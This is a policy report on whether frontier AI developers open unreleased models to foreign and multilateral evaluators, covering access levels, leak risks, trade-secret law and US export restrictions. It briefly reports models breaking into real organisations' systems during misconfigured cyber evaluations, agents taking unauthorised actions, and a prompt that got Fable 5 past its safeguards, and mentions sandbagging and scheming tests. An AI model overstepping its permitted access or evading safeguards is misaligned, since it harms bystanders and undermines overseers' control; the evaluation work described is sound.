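# Whether frontier AI developers will open unreleased models to foreign and multilateral evaluators

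## What access evaluators ask for, and who they are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability so far. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models in-house before putting them on sale, and sometimes let outsiders test them too. The outsiders may be private research groups, offices of the developer's own government, or offices of a foreign government. Whether foreign evaluators get access depends on what they ask for, what the developer expects to gain or lose, what its home government permits, and how much pressure the evaluators can apply.

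### What an evaluation is, and why it comes before release

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, defines a third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation other than its developer. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack. Others look for bad propensities, such as deceiving the user. In safeguard testing, the evaluator tries to get past the model's refusals and filters. Human uplift studies measure how much the model would help a malicious person carry out a harmful task in real life.

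The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a capability test on 1 December 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each AI agent started on an attacker's computer without credentials and tried to take administrative control of the research division's systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

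AISI attached several caveats to the result. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better start than AISI had intended. But better tooling or a bigger budget might have raised the scores, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The models also ran without their usual safeguards, which matters for access because the commercial product's guardrails hide what the model can do. Its usage limits may also allow too few runs for reliable statistics. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons for access before release in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that a danger found after release comes too late to change the release decision.

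Even with early access, evaluators may test a different version from the one released, because the developer may keep changing the model in the last weeks before release. Evaluators also usually have little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can find obvious weaknesses in a few weeks or less, but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones in that time.

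### How deep the access goes

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its output, which sometimes includes its written reasoning. That is enough for a test like Zero Energy, in which the evaluator gives an agent a goal and watches what it does. But nobody can try every prompt, so a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger phrase may pass.

Black-box access is much more useful when it includes a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses all twenty of an evaluator's questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or only trained to refuse. Asking the helpful-only version the same questions distinguishes the two. Developers can also switch off classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers.

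Grey-box access gives evaluators some of a model's internal workings, such as its log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word-fragment. If a model would get a multiple-choice question right 30 per cent of the time, a black-box evaluator who asks it a hundred times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Log-probabilities can give the model's probability for each option directly. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, to check whether a little extra training brings out a harmful ability that prompting missed.

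White-box access gives evaluators a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its gradients (the signals that steer its training) and, on some definitions, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). One white-box test looks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The evaluator records activations while the model does its best and while it follows an instruction to fail, trains a simple detector to tell the two apart, and then runs the detector during the actual evaluation. Researchers have done similar white-box work on models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators piloting it on a closed model.

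Definitions of white-box access differ slightly. Hurel and colleagues include the weights, the training data and the development records. Charnock and colleagues include arrangements in which the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal states through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a copy of the weights and still allow white-box testing under the second definition, though each lesser form of access carries its own security risks.

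Zero data retention, a separate request, protects the evaluator because the developer does not store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This matters much more to a government whose questions draw on classified weapons research than to a private tester using public questions, because the classified questions alone would reveal what the government knows to the developer or anyone who broke into its servers. Stored questions could also end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil them as a test.

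### What news reports run together

"Access" to a model can mean permission to evaluate it, use it, or read its documentation. Project Glasswing is the best-known case of permission to use a model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as giving large technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, which was still unreleased. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

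The partners' job was to find and fix holes in software, and the model was good at it. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A bank that searches its own code with Mythos learns something about the model, but it isn't trying to measure the model's limits, and Anthropic did not ask it whether the model was safe to release. When a report says that a public body such as ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is obtaining a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5, it matters whether the agency may examine the model or only use it to defend itself.

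A developer can also give an outsider documents, such as training-data summaries, internal test results and descriptions of safeguards, without letting the outsider prompt the model. Some disclosures reveal very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a private evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful to know but impossible to check. Full transcripts of internal tests would reveal much more, letting an evaluator see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Documents do not replace testing, however. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden backdoor can be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has read the complete training data.

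The word "unreleased" can also mislead. Pre-release access means permission to test a model, or an earlier version of it, before customers can use it. Mythos Preview was unreleased in the sense that the public could not buy it, but dozens of organisations were already running it in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a product offered only to vetted security specialists. A government that receives either model after those customers has restricted access, but not pre-release access. Restrictions on foreign access can also apply to models that have been released. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 had already been on general release for three days.

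### Whom the evaluators answer to

Private evaluators negotiate their terms with the developer. METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals nobody intended), and Irregular specialises in cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that their independence is limited because developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Six American technology companies promised in September 2026 to accept third-party evaluations, but the promise is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

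The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based. For American developers, its tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By October 2026 the office had a new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which has that name as its title, describes the office as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Whom the office answers to became less clear in November, when the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story carried by PBS News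 as *AP sources* (2026).

An allied government has no such claim on the developer. AISI is the leading example. It is a directorate of Britain's science ministry, founded in 2023, with more than 100 technical staff and what it calls "priority access to top models". It is not a regulator, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. It offers them skill and a record of 30 models assessed between 2023 and 2025.

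The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, may demand information and documents under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. Unlike AISI, which can only report a fault, the Office can act on one. Developers may be more willing to give access to ENISA, which has no part in enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

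Which state counts as a rival depends on where the developer is based. For OpenAI it would be China, whose industry ministry oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body that tests AI models. For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, it would be the United States. Rivals already test each other's models once the weights are public. NIST records that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and AISI found that DeepSeek's model and another open one, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Neither office needed the developer's consent, since anyone can download the weights. Consent matters only when the weights are closed or the model is unreleased.

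A multilateral evaluator, such as a United Nations body, would answer to several governments. The AI Office also acts for many states, but to developers it is a regulator because of its legal powers. A United Nations evaluator without such powers would need developers' consent, and its members would probably include rival states.

### The Bletchley pledge of 2023

Voluntary government testing became an international undertaking at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the summit that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested their safety (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). On 2 November, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral AI, and agreed that models should be tested before and after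 deployment. Britain launched the institute that later became AISI. The deal was not legally binding, and China did not sign it, according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*.

The press reported at the time that the companies had agreed to let Britain test their latest models. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it, governments recognise a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments of "aligned interests" as appropriate. Countries where a model will only be used can expect to receive the results when sharing them is safe. The pledge therefore gave the home government first claim on testing and left foreign testers to rely on goodwill, even though Britain, the summit's host, was about to become the most active foreign tester.

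Developers' willingness to give access can change within weeks. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its new models to test, but by 1 December AISI was publishing results on GPT-6.2 Astra. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so a foreign government could not read the rules that might determine how soon it got access. A developer can refuse access, its home government can forbid it to agree, and in Europe a regulator can require it to agree. When those three disagree, who decides whether a foreign evaluator gets access, and on what grounds?

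## What a developer risks and gains by opening an unreleased model

A developer deciding whether to let outsiders test a closed model weighs the benefits it hopes for against the chance of a leak, the time the test takes and the reaction of its home government. Developers rarely publish this reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from security research and from their survey answers about the access they grant.

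### What could leak

Hurel and colleagues listed seven security risks with the help of 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. Someone could steal a working copy of the model (model theft) or learn enough about its training to build a similar one (capability reconstruction). Someone could also alter the model, for example by planting a hidden backdoor (model manipulation), or find ways past its refusals (safety bypass). An evaluator could reveal sensitive material by mistake (accidental exposure), have its login details stolen (credential compromise), or still have a working login after the test ends (access persistence). Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to do real-world harm, as a possible result of these risks.

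The closest precedent for a leak through outside evaluators is Meta's LLaMA. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of the model, which was still under development, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the other cases that Hurel and colleagues cite involve customers, employees or suppliers. For example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the data centres where Google trains its models. Such cases can show a developer how a leak might happen, but not how often evaluators cause one.

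Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each risk. They count six kinds of access in their summary, but their matrix has eight rows. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means it helps meaningfully, and low means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for five of the risks, with a dash where they saw no link.

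| Access given to the evaluator | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
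| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and test environment | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

In their view, permission to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall, because an intruder could plant something that stays in the model for all later users. Permission to read the internals is the most useful to a thief, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Prompting is among the safest kinds of access, but they rate its risk of safety bypass as high, which is awkward because a safeguard tester's job is to look for ways past the model's refusals.

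Two facts about the project limit how far a foreign government can rely on its findings. Google supported it and has a stake in how much access outsiders get, although the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Hurel and colleagues also rated only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, and expressly left out government regulators. Applying their matrix to a foreign government is therefore an inference, which could overstate or understate the risk. A state agency used to handling secrets may protect a login better than a small research group. But it is also a more attractive target for spies, and its own government may want to keep what it learns. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the main threats for every deliberate attack on their list. If the evaluator belongs to a rival state, the developer has to consider that the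 evaluator and the likely thief may work for the same government.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can steal a model without a break-in by using distillation, which involves sending the model many prompts, recording the answers and training another model to give similar ones. If the answers include written reasoning, the second model can learn the steps as well as the conclusions. Log-probabilities are even more useful for copying because they also cover words the model could have produced but didn't. Giving them to an evaluator for more precise measurement therefore also provides better material for a copy.

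OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through heavy automated querying. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI was alleging abuse of its API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts, rather than illegal entry. They also cite experiments in which researchers recovered part of a commercial language model.

The DeepSeek case also points to a risk in giving evaluators early access. If any customer can distil a model once it is on sale, a dishonest evaluator who sees it three weeks early gains a three-week head start, plus access to whatever the commercial version withholds. The evaluator's advantage is larger if the developer never sells the model to the public, or if the evaluator has the helpful-only version, which customers don't get. The matrix has no separate row for the helpful-only version and counts access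 to it as prompting, although a thief who stole a login to it would have a capable model that refuses no requests.

Developers can cap an evaluator's queries, which slows distillation but also makes the test less precise. They can also look for suspicious patterns, and Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and reviewing queries, but this conflicts with zero data retention. A developer that has promised not to store a foreign government's prompts can still count them, but it can't check later whether they looked more like a test of weapons capabilities or an attempt to collect training data.

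### Why secrecy has to look reasonable

Developers protect their weights and training methods largely as trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The European Union's 2016 directive and Britain's 2018 regulations set much the same test. A company can show a secret to outsiders without losing protection if they have a duty to keep it secret, which a non-disclosure agreement creates.

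*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation of confidence loses the property right in it. Monsanto could therefore seek compensation for the disclosure of data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted after Congress allowed the agency to use and disclose such data.

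A developer's lawyers would ask whether a foreign evaluator has promised confidentiality in writing, whether its own law allows it to keep that promise, and whether the developer could sue if it didn't. States are immune from foreign courts for many of their acts, and the United Nations is immune from national courts unless it waives immunity. Even a successful lawsuit would bring money but wouldn't restore secrecy, because nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

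Distillation is even harder to fit into this law, because the American statute does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to discover a secret. If an evaluator copied a model using its answers, the developer might do better to sue for breach of contract. The developer therefore has reason to ban distillation in the access agreement, even for an evaluator it trusts. It also has reason to require its approval before the evaluator publishes, since a careless report could disclose secrets too.

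### What developers currently allow

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best comparison of actual practice. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers. The grades are based on public documents and a questionnaire, with evidence collected until 3 June 2026. The table shows the index's findings on testing before release.

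| Developer and model | Outside testers include | Deepest access | Longest access | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks | Evaluators need OpenAI's approval for pre-release findings |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Left blank | Left blank | Evaluators may publish after Anthropic's review |
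| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | 2–3 weeks | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Helpful-only or base model | Left blank | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | – | – |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Nothing reported | – | – | – |

No developer reported granting either of the two deeper levels of access listed in the questionnaire, which were fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's activations or weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were willing to remove refusals or filters, but they limited evaluators to forms of prompting and did not give the access that Hurel and colleagues rate as a high theft risk.

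AISI is the only foreign government body in the answers. OpenAI gave the institute a model to prompt and also shared its prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitor models. OpenAI told the institute that this had allowed more rigorous stress-testing. Safeguard information could help an attacker, but it would be much less useful to a competitor than the weights. A developer can therefore trust a foreign government with quite detailed information in one area without opening everything.

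In both of the institute's 2025 editions and again in 2026, OpenAI reported access of two to three weeks, up to the helpful-only or base version. The terms in the July edition were for o3, and those in the winter edition, dated 2 December (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), were for GPT-5. In the winter edition, Google DeepMind reported access of three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, longer than it later reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter test may reflect a smaller update, because Google DeepMind does not regard 3.1 Pro as a new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Meta gave no information about Llama 4 but later named eight organisations for Muse Spark.

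xAI's answers are harder to interpret. It reported no outside testing in July 2025. In the winter edition it reported unnamed testers with a helpful-only or base version of Grok-4 for more than five weeks, the longest access any company claimed. It then skipped the 2026 questionnaire, as did Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A missing answer doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, and Mistral accepted the principle of outside testing at Bletchley. Z.ai is different, because it did answer and said that it had commissioned no such tests, although in 2025 it had named CAICT as an evaluator.

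Data retention also matters to foreign governments. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it did not log or keep outside evaluators' prompts or the model's outputs unless the evaluators agreed to share them. OpenAI offers zero data retention on request, but warns that it is not always technically possible before release. A government with classified questions would need to settle the retention terms before testing, and might have to save its most sensitive questions for a later version.

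Developers keep much control over what the public learns. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about their tests of a released model, but puts findings from before release under a non-disclosure agreement. It also has the final say over what appears in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. This control need not distort the findings. METR published its own report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said the review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Some government findings stay private because the government prefers that.

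The reported periods also give some idea of how much a test delays a developer. An evaluator who gets the model for two or three weeks, while the developer is still running its own tests, may cause no delay. A delay is likelier if the evaluator arrives late, needs engineers to build a special interface, or finds a problem that the developer has to fix. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after many of the company's own teams had started using the model, so the results could still affect the public launch but not the decision to use it internally. Meta reported that its outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use.

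### When a test causes the harm

A cyber evaluation can harm uninvolved people. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and later resumed them. AISI has also reported on AI agents taking unauthorised actions.

In a test like Zero Energy, an agent attacks computers for hours without its usual safeguards, and the configuration of the test network may be the only barrier between it and other people's systems. If somebody has left a route open to the internet, a capable agent may find it. It may also mistake a real system for part of the exercise.

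The access matrix by Hurel and colleagues doesn't cover the risk that a model misbehaves without an outside attacker. They recognise this risk but concentrate on those that people create or amplify. A developer that relied only on their ratings would treat prompting as fairly safe, even when the prompts direct an autonomous agent to attack a network.

Foreign testing is also harder for the developer to supervise. If AISI or another government body runs the agent on its own computers, the developer may not be able to inspect the network first or stop the run when something goes wrong. The victims and the developer's home government could still blame the developer. Halting tests is a simple way to limit the damage, but a foreign evaluator that did nothing wrong can then lose access because of an incident in one laboratory. A halt also stops outside cyber tests just when the developer has learned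 that its models behave unexpectedly.

### What the developer gets in return

The first benefit to the developer is knowledge it lacks. Hurel and colleagues list extra capacity and a wider range of test methods among the reasons to use outside evaluators, and warn that commercial pressure can leave developers with blind spots. A government may offer more than a private tester because it can use classified weapons research to write test questions. If it tests several companies' models, it can also recognise a dangerous result that one company would take for normal.

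Early warning also saves the developer trouble, because a company that repairs a weak safeguard after launch has to deal with customers who depend on the product and attackers who may have found the same weakness. But a developer that releases a model after a government has told it about a serious flaw will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. If a government evaluator tests the model, OpenAI may no longer be the only one deciding whether authorities find out.

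Outside testing can also make a safety claim more believable if the tester is independent, which is an argument for using government bodies. OpenAI lists AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, but does not say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. It offers to pay all its testers, but never makes payment depend on the result. The developer's control over publication makes outside testing less credible, because readers can't tell what a company's summary has left out. None of the nine companies had published evidence that independent experts had reviewed its internal dangerous-capability tests, which is different from letting outsiders run their own.

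Outside testing may bring a modest reputational reward. The Future of Life Institute credited it as one reason OpenAI led the institute's risk-assessment category, though OpenAI's grade was only a C+. The five companies for which the institute found no outside testing got a D− or an F, but the category also covers internal tests, so outside testing accounts for only part of the gap.

The law gives developers a more practical reason to allow outside testing. When large developers release a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires them to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, so a company that used none must say so. Signatories of the EU's code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators in most cases, which ties outside testing to their business in the large EU market. But neither rule requires a developer to choose a foreign government's testers over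 a private firm.

The remaining benefit is government goodwill, one of the few that a private evaluator can't supply. A developer may hope that officials who have worked with its engineers will write better rules, buy its products or listen when it objects to a restriction. It may also want a government to call it before telling the press about a problem. Nobody has measured what such goodwill is worth, and it may disappear when ministers change.

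### A small model of the decision

Suppose that a developer puts a money value on each consideration. Let B be the benefit of the test and D the cost of any delay, including staff time. S is the expected penalty from the home government, or the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. L is the loss if the model leaks, and p is the chance of a leak that this evaluator adds. The developer comes out ahead if B − D − S is larger than p × L. The highest added chance of a leak that it can tolerate is therefore:

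p = (B − D − S) / L

The figures in these examples are invented, and L is $20 billion in each case. By admitting an allied government's institute, a developer would gain $500 million and lose $100 million to delay, and it expects no penalty for doing so. The net gain of $400 million is 2 per cent of $20 billion, so the developer can accept an added chance of up to 2 per cent of losing L.

If the home government disapproves and the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of a $3 billion penalty, S rises to $300 million and the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. The developer will now accept only a quarter of the risk it would have accepted before, even though the institute is just as skilled and careful. If S rose above $400 million, the limit would be negative, and the developer would refuse even if the institute could guarantee that nothing would leak. Better security lowers the chance of a leak,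 but it doesn't reduce a penalty that the home government imposes for the access itself.

A third body repeats tests that others have already run. Its work is worth $100 million to the developer, but the delay costs the same, so the limit is zero even with no penalty from home. A developer can therefore turn away a body that is neither hostile nor insecure because it offers too little.

The size of L also depends on what the evaluator receives. If prompting alone could cause a loss of at most $2 billion, the allied institute's limit would rise from 2 to 20 per cent. This would explain why developers are much more willing to let an evaluator prompt a model without refusals than to give the same evaluator a copy of its weights.

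A developer can use the formula to work out what it would have to believe, but not whether that belief is justified, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of p for any evaluator. The ratings by Hurel and colleagues don't provide one, since they describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how often attackers succeed. The formula also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million, but a company that such a leak would bankrupt should be more cautious.

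It also covers only one evaluator at a time. If five national institutes each add an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a leak, together they add about 2.5 per cent, but the fifth will probably discover less than the first. A developer might therefore admit one foreign institute and refuse the next, even if the two are equally competent. It may also refuse the first because it expects the others to demand the same access.

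The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to strangers. Adding a term for accidents during the test would capture only the part the developer has to pay for. If a stolen model helped somebody attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Those people would also get much of the benefit if a foreign evaluator discovered the danger in time. A decision that makes sense for the developer may therefore give evaluators more or less access than is best for everyone else.

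The developer can estimate B and D from earlier releases. S is harder to estimate because it depends on officials, who can change their views before a test finishes. For example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

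## How Washington limits what American developers may share abroad

A developer willing to admit a foreign evaluator may still face objections from its home government. The government can ask the developer to hold back, and the developer may comply because it fears what would follow a refusal. The government can also attach conditions to a contract, since it both buys AI products and tests models. Finally, it can use the law, as the US Commerce Department did on 12 June 2026 when it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

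### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in partnership with the models' developers. Officials reasoned that American models are the most capable, so their dangers preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

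The plan also directs CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in foreign systems that Americans use, and to compare American models with those of adversaries. Where appropriate, CAISI is to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese frontier models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship. It is also to work with intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. A Chinese developer that let CAISI test an unreleased model would be giving access to an office that helps gather intelligence on companies like itself.

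The White House was suspicious of international bodies that had proposed rules for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. It complained that too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Its plan directs American diplomats to promote innovation and American values in these bodies and to "counter authoritarian influence". These passages concern rules and standards, and the plan does not discuss whether a United Nations body might test American models, though such a body could expect little help from Washington.

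Nothing in the plan forbids developers to share models with foreign evaluators. The closest passage calls for balancing the spread of cutting-edge AI against national security, but it recommends only that agencies help developers guard against hackers, insider threats and similar risks. Other passages favour more sharing. The administration wants to export American AI, including models, to allies, and it lets developers choose between open and closed release. It would be odd to let a company publish its weights to the world but forbid it to show a closed model to a British institute. Still, the plan only recommends policy, so it neither stops developers from sharing models nor protects them from a later order against doing so.

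### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow classified testing.

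These agreements did not prevent foreign testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that both the US government and AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. A contract could still restrict foreign access in narrower ways. For example, if a classified question exposed a weakness, the US government could forbid the developer from showing the question or the answer to anyone abroad. The developer might then fix the weakness without being able to explain the fix to AISI, which would have to find the weakness itself.

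The government also has influence as a customer. RUSI notes that giving American officials early access may help a developer win contracts, which is a commercial reason to offer more than it must. The government can also use this influence as a threat. After Anthropic quarrelled with the Defense Department over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. The government can therefore make a developer hesitate to admit foreign testers without writing a ban into a contract.

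### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gives the federal government a chance to see some models before almost anyone else. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up the arrangement. They were to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

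A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. During its preview, the government must accept confidentiality, security and non-disclosure conditions, much as a private evaluator would.

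The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Any of these periods could delay a foreign evaluator. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and gives the US government the full 30 days. If AISI can start only after that, a three-week test runs from 1 October to 22 October. A developer that wants to launch sooner must shorten the test or let AISI start at the same time as the US government.

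The order never mentions foreign evaluators, so it is unclear whether AISI would have to wait. AISI might count as a trusted partner, in which case American officials would help decide whether it got access, and the government would get access first. But the order describes trusted partners as organisations that will help protect critical infrastructure, and AISI's main job is to test models. If AISI isn't a trusted partner, the order places no limit on when a developer may give it access. The White House's testing framework may clarify this, but it was still unpublished in September.

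The order is voluntary, and it expressly rules out reading Section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless expected the order to have "mandatory implications", since it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. The accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose on Anthropic's models the kind of compulsory control that the order does not authorize.

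### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

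Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official, via Axios, as saying that the government had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, so the administration seems to have tried asking first.

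At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited Bloomberg's copy. A developer that expects such a letter has to worry about prosecution as well as lost revenue.

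Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers would have had trouble complying too, because many had built the models into other software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a company might violate the order if an internal tool automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

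Lutnick's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. His second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards.

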